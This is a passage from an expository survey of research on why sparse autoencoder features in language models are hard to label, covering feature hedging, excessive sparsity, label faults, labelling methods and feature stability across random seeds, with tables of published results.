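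They found that most features in these groups still make sense alone, so the day-of-the-week feature is unusual. They looked for groups that seemed interpretable, so their examples don't show how often a label depends on other features. In GPT-2 small, features fired together less often and the groups became smaller as the dictionary grew from 768 to 49,152 features. This fits the superposition account, which predicts that larger dictionaries have more specific features. But the group for "of" also became more distinct in an SAE of the same size with about 22 active features per token instead of 80, so the strength of the sparsity constraint seems to matter too.

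### Whether features are units of meaning

If some features depend on others for their meaning, labelling them one at a time may be the wrong approach. Grindrod raises the related philosophical question of whether a word's meaning consists of smaller parts. If so, the meaning of "king" might combine features for masculinity, royalty and leadership, each present to some degree.

An SAE rebuilds activations by adding features, but successful reconstruction alone doesn't show that those features have meanings. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical and could help rebuild several words, but no column would be part of any word's meaning. Evidence that features have meanings has to come from how well people can interpret them.

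Many interpretable features don't look like basic parts. A random sample of 25 from Gemma 2 2B includes features for salt, air conditioning systems and pilots' credentials, which are about as specific as words. Others track syntax or the format of computer code. Larger dictionaries make features more specific, and absorption and conjunctions make them even less basic.

Grindrod also discusses the residuum problem, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to definitions. If the meaning of "red" contains "coloured", removing "coloured" should leave another possible meaning, but nothing seems to be red in every respect except being a colour. In the "growing" example, the feature for "grow" supplies most of the meaning and leaves little for the other three features to add. Grindrod doesn't endorse a solution to the problem.

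Grindrod instead defends holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on its relations to other expressions. Features would then be points in a network of similar meanings, just as words are. This argument is about theories of meaning, but it implies that a short label for a feature may leave out relations that matter, as "Tuesday" does for feature 8838.

Holism is less useful for explaining why particular features are hard to label, because it applies equally to all features. The feature for "salt" also has neighbours with related meanings, yet people label it easily. A label only has to describe when a feature fires and what it does, which is possible even if the feature is not a basic unit of meaning.

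## Experiments where the true concepts are known

When researchers working with natural text suspect that a feature mixes two concepts, they have no list of the model's concepts to check it against. Several experiments avoid this problem by using concepts that are known in advance. In some, researchers generate artificial activations from concepts they choose. In others, they study language models on text so simple that they already know which concepts it contains.

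### Merging concepts that occur together

The smallest experiment has two concepts and an SAE with one feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave the concepts perpendicular directions, so neither could interfere with the other. The feature still mixed the concepts whenever they were correlated. They call this mixing "hedging".

For an invented example, let concept 1 be "bird" and let concept 2 be whatever is specific to penguins. A penguin then has the activation (1, 1), and any other bird has (1, 0). Suppose that one bird in five is a penguin and that the SAE's only feature fires at strength 1 on every bird. With the decoder direction (1, 0), the feature reconstructs most birds exactly but misses the second entry on penguins, for an average squared error of 0.2. If it instead adds an amount v of concept 2 every time it fires, the average error is

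0.2(1 − v)² + 0.8v²

This is smallest at v = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. The reconstruction is now slightly wrong on every bird, but the average error is lower, so training moves the feature towards the mixture.

When concept 2 can also occur without concept 1, the SAE's fixed offset can supply its average level on those tokens. The feature then only has to add the difference:

v = P(2 given 1) − P(2 without 1)

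This formula simplifies by assuming that the feature fires equally strongly on every token with concept 1, but it still gives the right sign in all four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested.

| Relationship | P(2 given 1) | P(2 without 1) | v | What the trained feature contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only concept 1 |
| 2 occurs only with 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Concept 2 at about a quarter of the weight of concept 1 |
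| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Some of concept 2, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of concept 2 |

A high sparsity penalty helps only with the positive correlation, because a mixed encoder then also fires on tokens that contain only concept 2, which raises the penalty. It doesn't help with birds and penguins. Every penguin is a bird, so a bird feature with some penguin mixed in doesn't fire on any extra tokens.

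When the SAE had a feature for each concept, it separated the correlated concepts correctly. Hedging therefore happens when a concept has no feature of its own, and it gets worse in smaller dictionaries. Absorption requires the SAE to have features for both concepts, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows.

Hedging can also mislead a labeller. The trained encoder contained about as much of concept 2 as the decoder did, so a hedged bird feature would fire at about 1 on most birds and 1.25 on penguins. Its top-activating examples would all be penguins, even though four fifths of its activating tokens are other birds. In a language model, where a feature may pick up small amounts of many missing concepts, Chanin and colleagues expect the result to look like noise.

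To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues copied each trained SAE, added 64 features to the copy, and trained both versions on the same 250 million tokens. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore measured how much the old features' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new features' directions, and subtracted the difference along random directions.

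The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. The small remaining values are weaker evidence than the trend, because activations vary more in some directions than in others, so training noise might line up with learned directions more than with random ones.

They also added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly appears in such links. This fits the bird example well, but the "rel" feature is easy for a person to label, so a feature can hedge and still have a sensible label.

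### Allowing too few features to fire

An SAE with a feature for every concept can still merge concepts if too few features may fire at once. Suppose one feature represents French text and another represents poetry, so a French poem should activate both. If the SAE allows only the French feature to fire, its reconstruction lacks the poetry part of the activation. When this happens on a fifth of the tokens that activate the French feature, the calculation is the same as for penguins, and adding 0.2 of the poetry direction to the French feature lowers the error from 0.2 to 0.16.

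Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five concepts, each present in 40% of the inputs, so that an input contained two on average. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first.

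When concepts were negatively correlated, the features instead acquired negative amounts of other concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Nearly every pair of topics in a language rarely occurs together, so a feature could pick up negative amounts of many other topics.

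They repeated the experiment with 50 concepts that had random correlations, of which 11 were present on average.

| Average number of active features | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every feature mixed several concepts |
| 11 | Every feature matched one concept |
| 18 | Many features were correct, but others mixed concepts |

When limited to five active features, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true concepts, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct one. They also prove that when the limit is too low, changing the correct solution slightly towards a mixture always reduces its error, so more training would not help.

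The features for the most frequent concepts degraded most when the limit was too low, which is the opposite of what the toy model of superposition predicts. This may be because a frequent concept occurs alongside more of the concepts that the limit leaves out, so its feature can reduce more of the resulting error. The result fits the complaint that the most active features lack labels, but it doesn't depend on grammar. The most common concept was also only about seven times as frequent as the rarest, a much smaller difference than between common and rare words.

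Nobody knows how many concepts are present at a token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. If many features contain pieces of the same concepts, their decoder directions should be more alike. In the experiment with 50 concepts, pairs of decoder directions were least similar on average at the correct setting of 11.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active. Settings near 200 also gave the best results on more than 100 tests of how well a few features detect a known concept. Many public SAEs keep fewer than 100 features active, and some of those described earlier keep only 10 to 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

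The evidence that 10 or 20 active features is too few is stronger than the evidence for 200. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out settings that are too low. There may also be no single correct number, since with 750 active features, some seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

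*Feature Hedging* found that the number of active features mattered much less than the size of the dictionary. But its method detects mixing by adding features, so it may miss mixing that occurs because existing features are not allowed to fire. Neither work asked people to label features at different sparsity settings, which would directly test whether excessive sparsity makes features harder to label.

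### Dominant features in synthetic data

Zhang and Wang found that, in real models, labels predict activations slightly less well for the most dominant quarter of features than for the rest. A language model wrote the labels, so the gap could come from poor labels rather than poor features. To avoid relying on labels, they trained 210 SAEs with 128 to 1,024 features on synthetic data with known concepts.

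For each feature, they looked for the concept that was most consistently present when it fired. Let r be the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present, and let p be the share of all examples that contain the concept. The score is

(r − p)/(1 − p)

The score is 1 for a feature that fires only when the concept is present, even if it misses some cases, and 0 for one that fires regardless of the concept. For example, if a concept is present in 20% of all examples and in 28% of those that activate the feature, the score is 0.1. Zhang and Wang chose the best concept for each feature on 25,000 examples and calculated the score on another 25,000, so that a chance match would not raise the score.

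The dominant quarter of features had an average score of 0.094 in the smallest SAEs and 0.085 in the largest, while the other features averaged 0.104 at both sizes. The dominant quarter scored lower at all six sizes, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

However, the scores are low in both groups, so most features in these SAEs fit no single concept well. Frequent firing may also explain some of the gap. If a feature fires on 40% of examples, a concept present in 10% of examples can account for at most a quarter of its firings. In real models, the gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing frequencies, but that control doesn't cover the synthetic data.

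The ranking reverses when Zhang and Wang calculate, in 105 of the SAEs, how closely each feature's activation correlates with its best-matching single concept, conjunction of two concepts ("both") and mixture of two concepts ("either").

| Best match | Dominant quarter | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.447 | 0.273 |
| Both of two concepts | 0.143 | 0.067 |
| Either of two concepts | 0.616 | 0.363 |

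Dominant features therefore track their best concept more closely than other features do, but they also fire more often when it is absent. The high value for "either" suggests that these features resemble mixtures more than conjunctions. But "either" is also the most frequent of the three targets, so it more easily matches features that fire often.

The concepts here are artificial variables, so function words cannot cause the dominant features' poor fit. If function words make dominant features harder to label in real models, they may add to a problem that exists without them.

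### Models trained on formal languages

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) uses activations from language models instead of artificial ones, but trains the models on strings that follow explicit rules rather than on natural text. The three languages are matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and a small fragment of English with subjects, verbs and objects. A separate two-layer transformer learned each language well enough that over 99% of its output followed the rules.

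The rules determine which variables a model needs to track. A model that writes brackets has to track how many are still open. One SAE feature fired when this number passed a threshold, for example above 11 when the average was 8.3. Other features linked an opening bracket to the bracket that closed it, mostly where few brackets were open. These features give partial information about the count but not its exact value.

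In the arithmetic language, the corresponding variable is the number of expressions still needed to complete the string. Menon and colleagues found a feature that fired when exactly one expression was missing. In the English fragment, they found a feature for each part of speech, including one that fired only on adjectives.

All of these results depended on the SAE's training method. SAEs that kept a fixed number of features active produced interpretable features in all three languages, but those with a sparsity penalty consistently failed to. The researchers also replaced the transformer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the output still followed the rules. "Rescaled" in the table means they normalized both the input and the reconstruction.

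| Language | Sparsity penalty | Fixed number active | Fixed number active, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.01% | 49.27% | 0.06% |
| Arithmetic | 33.31% | 99.88% | 0.0% |
| English fragment | 0.29% | 92.46% | 0.37% |

These are averages over several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so a well-chosen penalty might do much better than the average in its column. But every column used the same language model. If one SAE has a feature for adjectives and another has no interpretable features, the second SAE's missing labels come from how it was trained, not from what the language model represents.

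Menon and colleagues then tested whether the model used the features they could label. They held the arithmetic feature at zero, at its largest value or at the negative of that value while the model completed a string. If the feature controlled the count, the model should have written too many or too few expressions. In their four examples, which needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, the model wrote the correct number every time. Changing the adjective feature had essentially no visible effect on the output's parts of speech or grammar.

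A feature can thus match a true variable and have a label that accurately describes when it fires, yet still not influence the output. One possible reason is that the model carries the same information in other features, which the researchers left unchanged.

Formal languages are useful for testing whether an SAE recovers the variables behind a text, but they leave out most of what might make real features hard to label. They have few rules and small vocabularies, so a model trained on them may need little superposition. They also have no topics or styles that could mix with grammar.

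### Supervised and unsupervised features

Researchers can run a similar test on larger models by restricting the text. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The subject and object came from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five. Each word in a given position, such as "actor" as subject, counts as one concept, which gives 159 in total.

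Zhang and McCoy compared three kinds of SAE on the vectors that represent whole sentences. The unsupervised kind kept a fixed number of features active and received no information about the concepts. The supervised kind had an extra loss term that matched features to the concepts. They built the constructed kind without training an SAE, by fitting a formula that combines a word's vector with a vector for its position and calculating a feature for each concept from that formula.

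The quality score is the probability that a concept's feature is more active on a sentence that contains the concept than on one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Unsupervised | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| OLMo2-13B | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
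| Qwen3-8B | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

The supervised and constructed features show that an encoder can read these concepts almost perfectly in every model. Where the unsupervised features do worse, an encoder could have read the concepts, but training did not isolate them. Zhang and McCoy consider a lower score unsurprising, because unsupervised training does not specify which concepts an SAE should find. The SAE may also have learned different concepts. For example, a feature that responds to "actor" in either position would score poorly here but would be easy to label.

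Lower reconstruction error again didn't reliably mean that the features matched the concepts better. In the first three models in the table, which produce sentence embeddings, the unsupervised SAEs reconstructed the vectors best, but their features matched the concepts least well. For ModernBERT, they explained 98.0% of the variance, and the supervised SAEs explained 96.8%. In the three language models, the supervised SAEs were better on both measures. Unsupervised training on those models seems to have missed features that would have reconstructed the activations better, unless the supervised SAEs had more features active.

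The sentences make the task unusually easy. Each contains three concepts, and "the" appears twice in every sentence at the same positions, so it can't compete with other words for features. The comparison therefore can't test frequency bias. It also can't reproduce the crowding that the superposition explanation requires, because there are only 159 concepts to store.

### SAEs on random transformers

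A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so its features cannot reflect training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

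The control used the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The word "the", for example, had a different vector at each occurrence, so an SAE had no consistent pattern to find.

For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used each label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. Labels for random transformers, which had learned nothing, scored much closer to those for trained transformers than to those for the control.

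Heap and colleagues conclude that many features probably reflect the statistics of the text and the design of the transformer, not computations that the model learned. They don't claim that the two sets of features are the same. They suspected that random transformers produced simpler features, and measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

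where pₜ is the share of the activation in the feature's top examples that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy tended to be lower in the random transformers, whose features often responded to one token or a few. In trained transformers it rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later layers have more abstract features. The automated scores did not reflect this difference.

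Single-token features don't require any learning, because even a random network gives the same token similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the wider result. The text itself may consist of many sparse, overlapping signals that a random network preserves, or the network may create or strengthen that structure. They found some support for both in toy models and left the question open.

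Bricken and colleagues found partly similar results in an informal control with shuffled weights, but they could not make sense of most features that were not tied to a single token. A person reading examples may notice a lack of meaning that an automated score misses, although the models and SAEs also differed between the studies.

The result counts against a simple version of the frequency bias explanation. If representing the statistics of common tokens were enough to make features hard to label, SAEs on random transformers should have many features with poor labels, but the labels for their features scored about as well as those for trained models. However, Heap and colleagues chose features at random and did not report separate scores for function words or dominant features. If a few dense features supplied much of the activation and had no good labels, a sample of 100 could easily have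 missed them.

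## When the label is at fault and not the feature

A feature can follow a clear rule and still have a wrong label. If this happens often, superposition and frequency bias explain fewer labeling failures than the total count suggests, because some failures come from how people and language models write labels.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that a language model had labelled "references to coffee", but that also fires on "coffin". A simpler reading is that the feature responds to the letters "coff", though someone who trusted the label might conclude that it mixes two unrelated concepts. To see what the feature does, the researchers suppressed it while Llama continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Llama normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed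 it used other words that kept the meaning, such as "casket".

Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" also fires on "mor" in other words. The feature would be easy to understand if its label named those letters. But they also found many features with no meaningful interpretation. They selected their examples individually, so the examples don't show how common wrong labels are.

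### What the strongest examples hide

Another feature in the same work is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It also fires on "exposure" in a sentence about photography, so "the word 'exposure'" would be a better label.

Reading only the top-activating examples can produce a label that is too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature fires at strengths of 6 to 10 in texts about hazards and 4 to 8 in equally common texts about photography. In a large corpus, the 20 strongest examples would almost certainly all be about hazards, even though half of the feature's activations come from photography.

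The problem may be worse for features that fire often. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires 100 times, so the top 20 examples are a fifth of its activations. A dense feature that fires on 10% of tokens fires a million times, so the top 20 are only 0.002%. This may partly explain the slightly lower label scores that Zhang and Wang found for dominant features.

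Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how the choice of examples affects labels. They had a language model label more than 500 features, using either the strongest examples or examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Another model then used only the label to decide which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, ten from each tenth of the activation range.

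Labels based on the strongest examples were more specific and better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature. But they missed more of the passages that did activate it, especially those that activated it weakly. Testing the labels only on strong activations would have hidden this problem.

However, using the whole range can produce labels that are too broad to be useful. One label that Paulo and colleagues reproduce begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". It may be this broad because the examples have little in common, or because the labelling model missed a narrower pattern.

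Short excerpts can also hide why a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues showed their labelling model passages of 32 tokens and expected it to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* cut each example to ten tokens on either side of the one that activated the feature, and many features then stopped firing on their own examples. A person reading such an excerpt can't see what activated the feature, because the necessary text is missing.

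### Testing features on similar text

The sensitivity study measures how reliably a feature fires on text similar to passages that activate it, without using a label. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 activating passages and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

One study sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened examples. Of these, 1,347 had labels with an automated score of at least 0.9. Most of those features fired reliably on new passages, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

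To check whether the new passages were really similar, human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's original examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. The low sensitivity therefore appears to be a fault of the features. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06).

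Two other observations suggest that the labels are at fault. Features with high sensitivity but low label scores mostly looked interpretable when the researchers read their examples, although the study gives no count. In early trials, new passages generated from both examples and automatic labels activated the features less often than passages generated from examples alone. The researchers suspected that some labels were too general or imprecise.

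### Testing features across languages

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* changes the language, alphabet or wording of a text but keeps its meaning. It uses 300 English sentences with Russian and Serbian translations. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert text between the two exactly.

The study selected features of Gemma 3 27B whose labels described a topic and that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. It then measured how often each feature failed to fire at the end of other versions of the sentence.

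| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the features failed to fire 77% to 96% of the time, so they depend on content. But in layer 53 they failed to fire on about a third of the sentences in Serbian Cyrillic, compared with a quarter of the same sentences in Latin letters. The study suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training data, but it did not test this directly.

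These rates reflect the features more than the labels. A label's wording affects the rates only by determining whether the feature counts as a topic feature, and the difference between the alphabets was similar when the study included all features.

In the study's hand check of 60 misses, 55 of the labels were judged to describe the feature's top-activating examples at least partly. However, only 35 of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, ten of them only partly. In these 35 cases, the feature failed to fire on its own concept. In the other 25, it had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept, so the label omitted part of what activates the feature. Elsewhere in the study, for example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners with unclear demands.

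The hand check therefore found many faults of both kinds, but only one person judged the cases, and he knew which alphabet the feature had missed. The study also recorded activations only at the last token, so it would have missed a feature that fired on the relevant word earlier in the sentence.

### Better labels for the same features

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write better labels. The method inserts a feature's decoder direction into the activations of a labelling model, which writes a label without reading any examples. The labelling model first learns from existing Neuronpedia labels, then proposes several labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts that fit each proposed label, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. Further training teaches the labelling model to prefer labels whose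 texts activate the feature strongly over plausible labels whose texts don't.

One feature in Llama 3.1 8B had a specific trigger, but GPT-5's label made it look grammatical. GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s", yet a test sentence with several such verbs, including "checks" and "signs", did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer's label was "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'" and similar variations, and a sentence listing three invented titles activated the feature strongly.

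He and colleagues also measured how often texts written from a label activate the feature. They tested two layers of each language model.

| Language model | Default Neuronpedia label | Claude Sonnet 4.5 label | SAEExplainer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0%, 27.8% | 40.0%, 49.4% | 46.1%, 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9%, 27.9% | 55.7%, 49.7% | 58.4%, 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.6%, 16.2% | 44.4%, 18.8% | 53.6%, 26.6% |

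In the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default labels comes from using a stronger labelling model. Since the features stay the same, the default labels must have caused many of the original failures. But with SAEExplainer's labels, between 42% and 73% of the texts still failed to activate the feature. These failures could come from the labels or from features with no consistent trigger.

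SAEExplainer may also repeat the bias of top examples. During training, it scores each label by the strongest activation that any of the label's texts produces, so a label that describes only the strongest trigger can score as well as one that covers everything that activates the feature. The sentence with "Hates" reached an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had stored for that feature. He et al. take this as evidence that the label is right, but it doesn't show whether the label also covers the weaker activations.

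An informal experiment in 2026 had less success giving a labelling model natural-language descriptions of the language model's activations instead of the passages that produced them. For 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, the resulting labels were barely better than chance at identifying passages that activated the feature. Ordinary labels based on example passages did no better.

A possible reason is that both methods based their labels on the five strongest examples, while the test passages came from the next ten. For one feature, the strongest examples were about selling products on the website Redbubble, but weaker ones included notes on a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit. A label based on the strongest examples would miss the weaker ones, though it is hard to see what a better label would be. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the labels, the features or the tests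 were at fault.

### Describing features by their effect on output

Some features activate on text with no simple pattern but have an obvious effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. To label such a feature from input text alone, a labelling model has to work out when those words are likely to come next, which can be much harder than noticing them in the output.

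To score a label for a feature's effect, they artificially strengthen the feature while the model writes, and compare the result with normal output. The score is

S = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

where p is the probability that another language model gives to the label after reading the text. A positive score means that the altered text makes the label more likely. Strong interventions can make almost any feature's effect obvious, so the comparison has to use interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

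On average, features whose input-based labels scored poorly had slightly higher scores for their effects. Many features that seemed uninterpretable from their inputs therefore had effects that a label could describe. The correlation was weak, however, and Paulo and colleagues don't report what share of unlabelled features can be labelled by their effects.

### Describing features by their weights

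Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without running any text through the model. They compare a feature's encoder row with the vectors that represent input tokens, and its decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens:

input score for token t = encoder row · input vector of t

output score for token t = decoder direction · output vector of t

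The decoder direction first goes through the model's usual normalization. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely to come next. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", which already suggest a label.

A feature passes Liu and Deng's test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. With output scores, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. They set each cutoff at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass.

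In Llama 3.1 8B, input scores worked well in the early layers and output scores in the late ones. Over half of the features in the last layer passed with output scores. But around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% passed with either kind of score, so many features there may represent something that no small group of tokens can describe.

Deleting features confirmed that the output scores reflect real effects. Liu and Deng sampled 100 passing features from each layer they tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, deleted them one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a comparable feature that had failed the test.

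Some features affect attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Some of these change which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others make later tokens more likely to attend to it. A feature can do this without matching any word or topic, so an accurate label might describe its effect, such as "makes later tokens attend to this one", rather than name a concept.

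### How many features a better label could rescue

If a better label makes a feature understandable, the problem was the earlier label rather than superposition or frequency bias. This holds only if the new label states a pattern that predicts new cases. "Words with the letters 'coff'" does this, since it predicts that the feature will fire on "coffer". "Socrates or Los Angeles" could accurately describe a mixed feature, but it only lists the triggers, and the feature is still mixed.

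Poor labels also can't easily explain the DECODE results, where the experts attributed most failures to noisy features rather than to the labelling models. The experts saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, so the failures didn't come from looking only at the top examples. Better labelling might not have helped much either, since in Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels written by a person scored about as well as those from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

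However, the experts judged features by the text that activated them, not by their effects, so the "reputation" feature could easily have looked noisy to them. Neither He and colleagues nor Liu and Deng started from features that people had failed to label, so their results don't show how many of the noisy features have a describable effect. To find out, researchers could strengthen each noisy feature, label its effect and check the label on new prompts.

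## What happens when the training is changed

If superposition or frequency bias causes unlabelled features, training an SAE in a way that removes the cause should produce fewer of them. Testing this means training a new SAE, and two SAEs can differ in many of their features even when only their random starting weights differ.

### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times,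 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a more favourable figure, an average similarity of 0.80 between matched decoder directions in SAEs with 16,384 features. But about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58, and the researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the most consistent features.

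In the largest comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% do. The shares of stable and unstable features depend on the type of SAE.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
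|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number, trained at several limits | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the SAE types that reconstruct activations better have fewer stable features. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than those with a fixed number of active features. Song and colleagues found the opposite after tuning each type for consistency, so the ranking may depend on the settings.

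Allowing more features to fire also makes them less stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three limits on the number of active features. With a limit of 64, 64% of the dictionary recurred in both other SAEs. This fell to 56% with a limit of 128 and 3.4% with a limit of 256. Many features never fired at the highest limit, but even among those that did, only about 16% recurred.

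This seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that most SAEs allow too few active features, but a feature can recur across seeds without being correct. An SAE has a lower loss if its bird feature has some penguin mixed in, so SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same mixture. The highest limit on active features was also unusually loose for Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have only 512 entries.

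### Labels for features that do not recur

Many features that appear in only one SAE have good labels. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write labels for features and then use them to distinguish passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. One feature's label, "Definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", scored 0.91. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, and that feature's label, about punctuation and connecting words, scored 0.46.

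The first label accurately describes one unit of one SAE, but it is poor evidence that the language model itself has a separate unit for articles in legal text, because the other SAE reconstructed the same activations without a matching feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features recurred, although their labels could still score well. Checking whether features recur can therefore reveal problems that automated label scores miss.

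Features that recur, called stable features, tend to have better labels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had a perfect automated score, although there were also about five times as many stable features overall. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Unstable features thus seem to respond more often to spelling than to meaning, but a label can still describe a spelling pattern.

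The most active features recur most reliably. Song and colleagues grouped features by how often they fired.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

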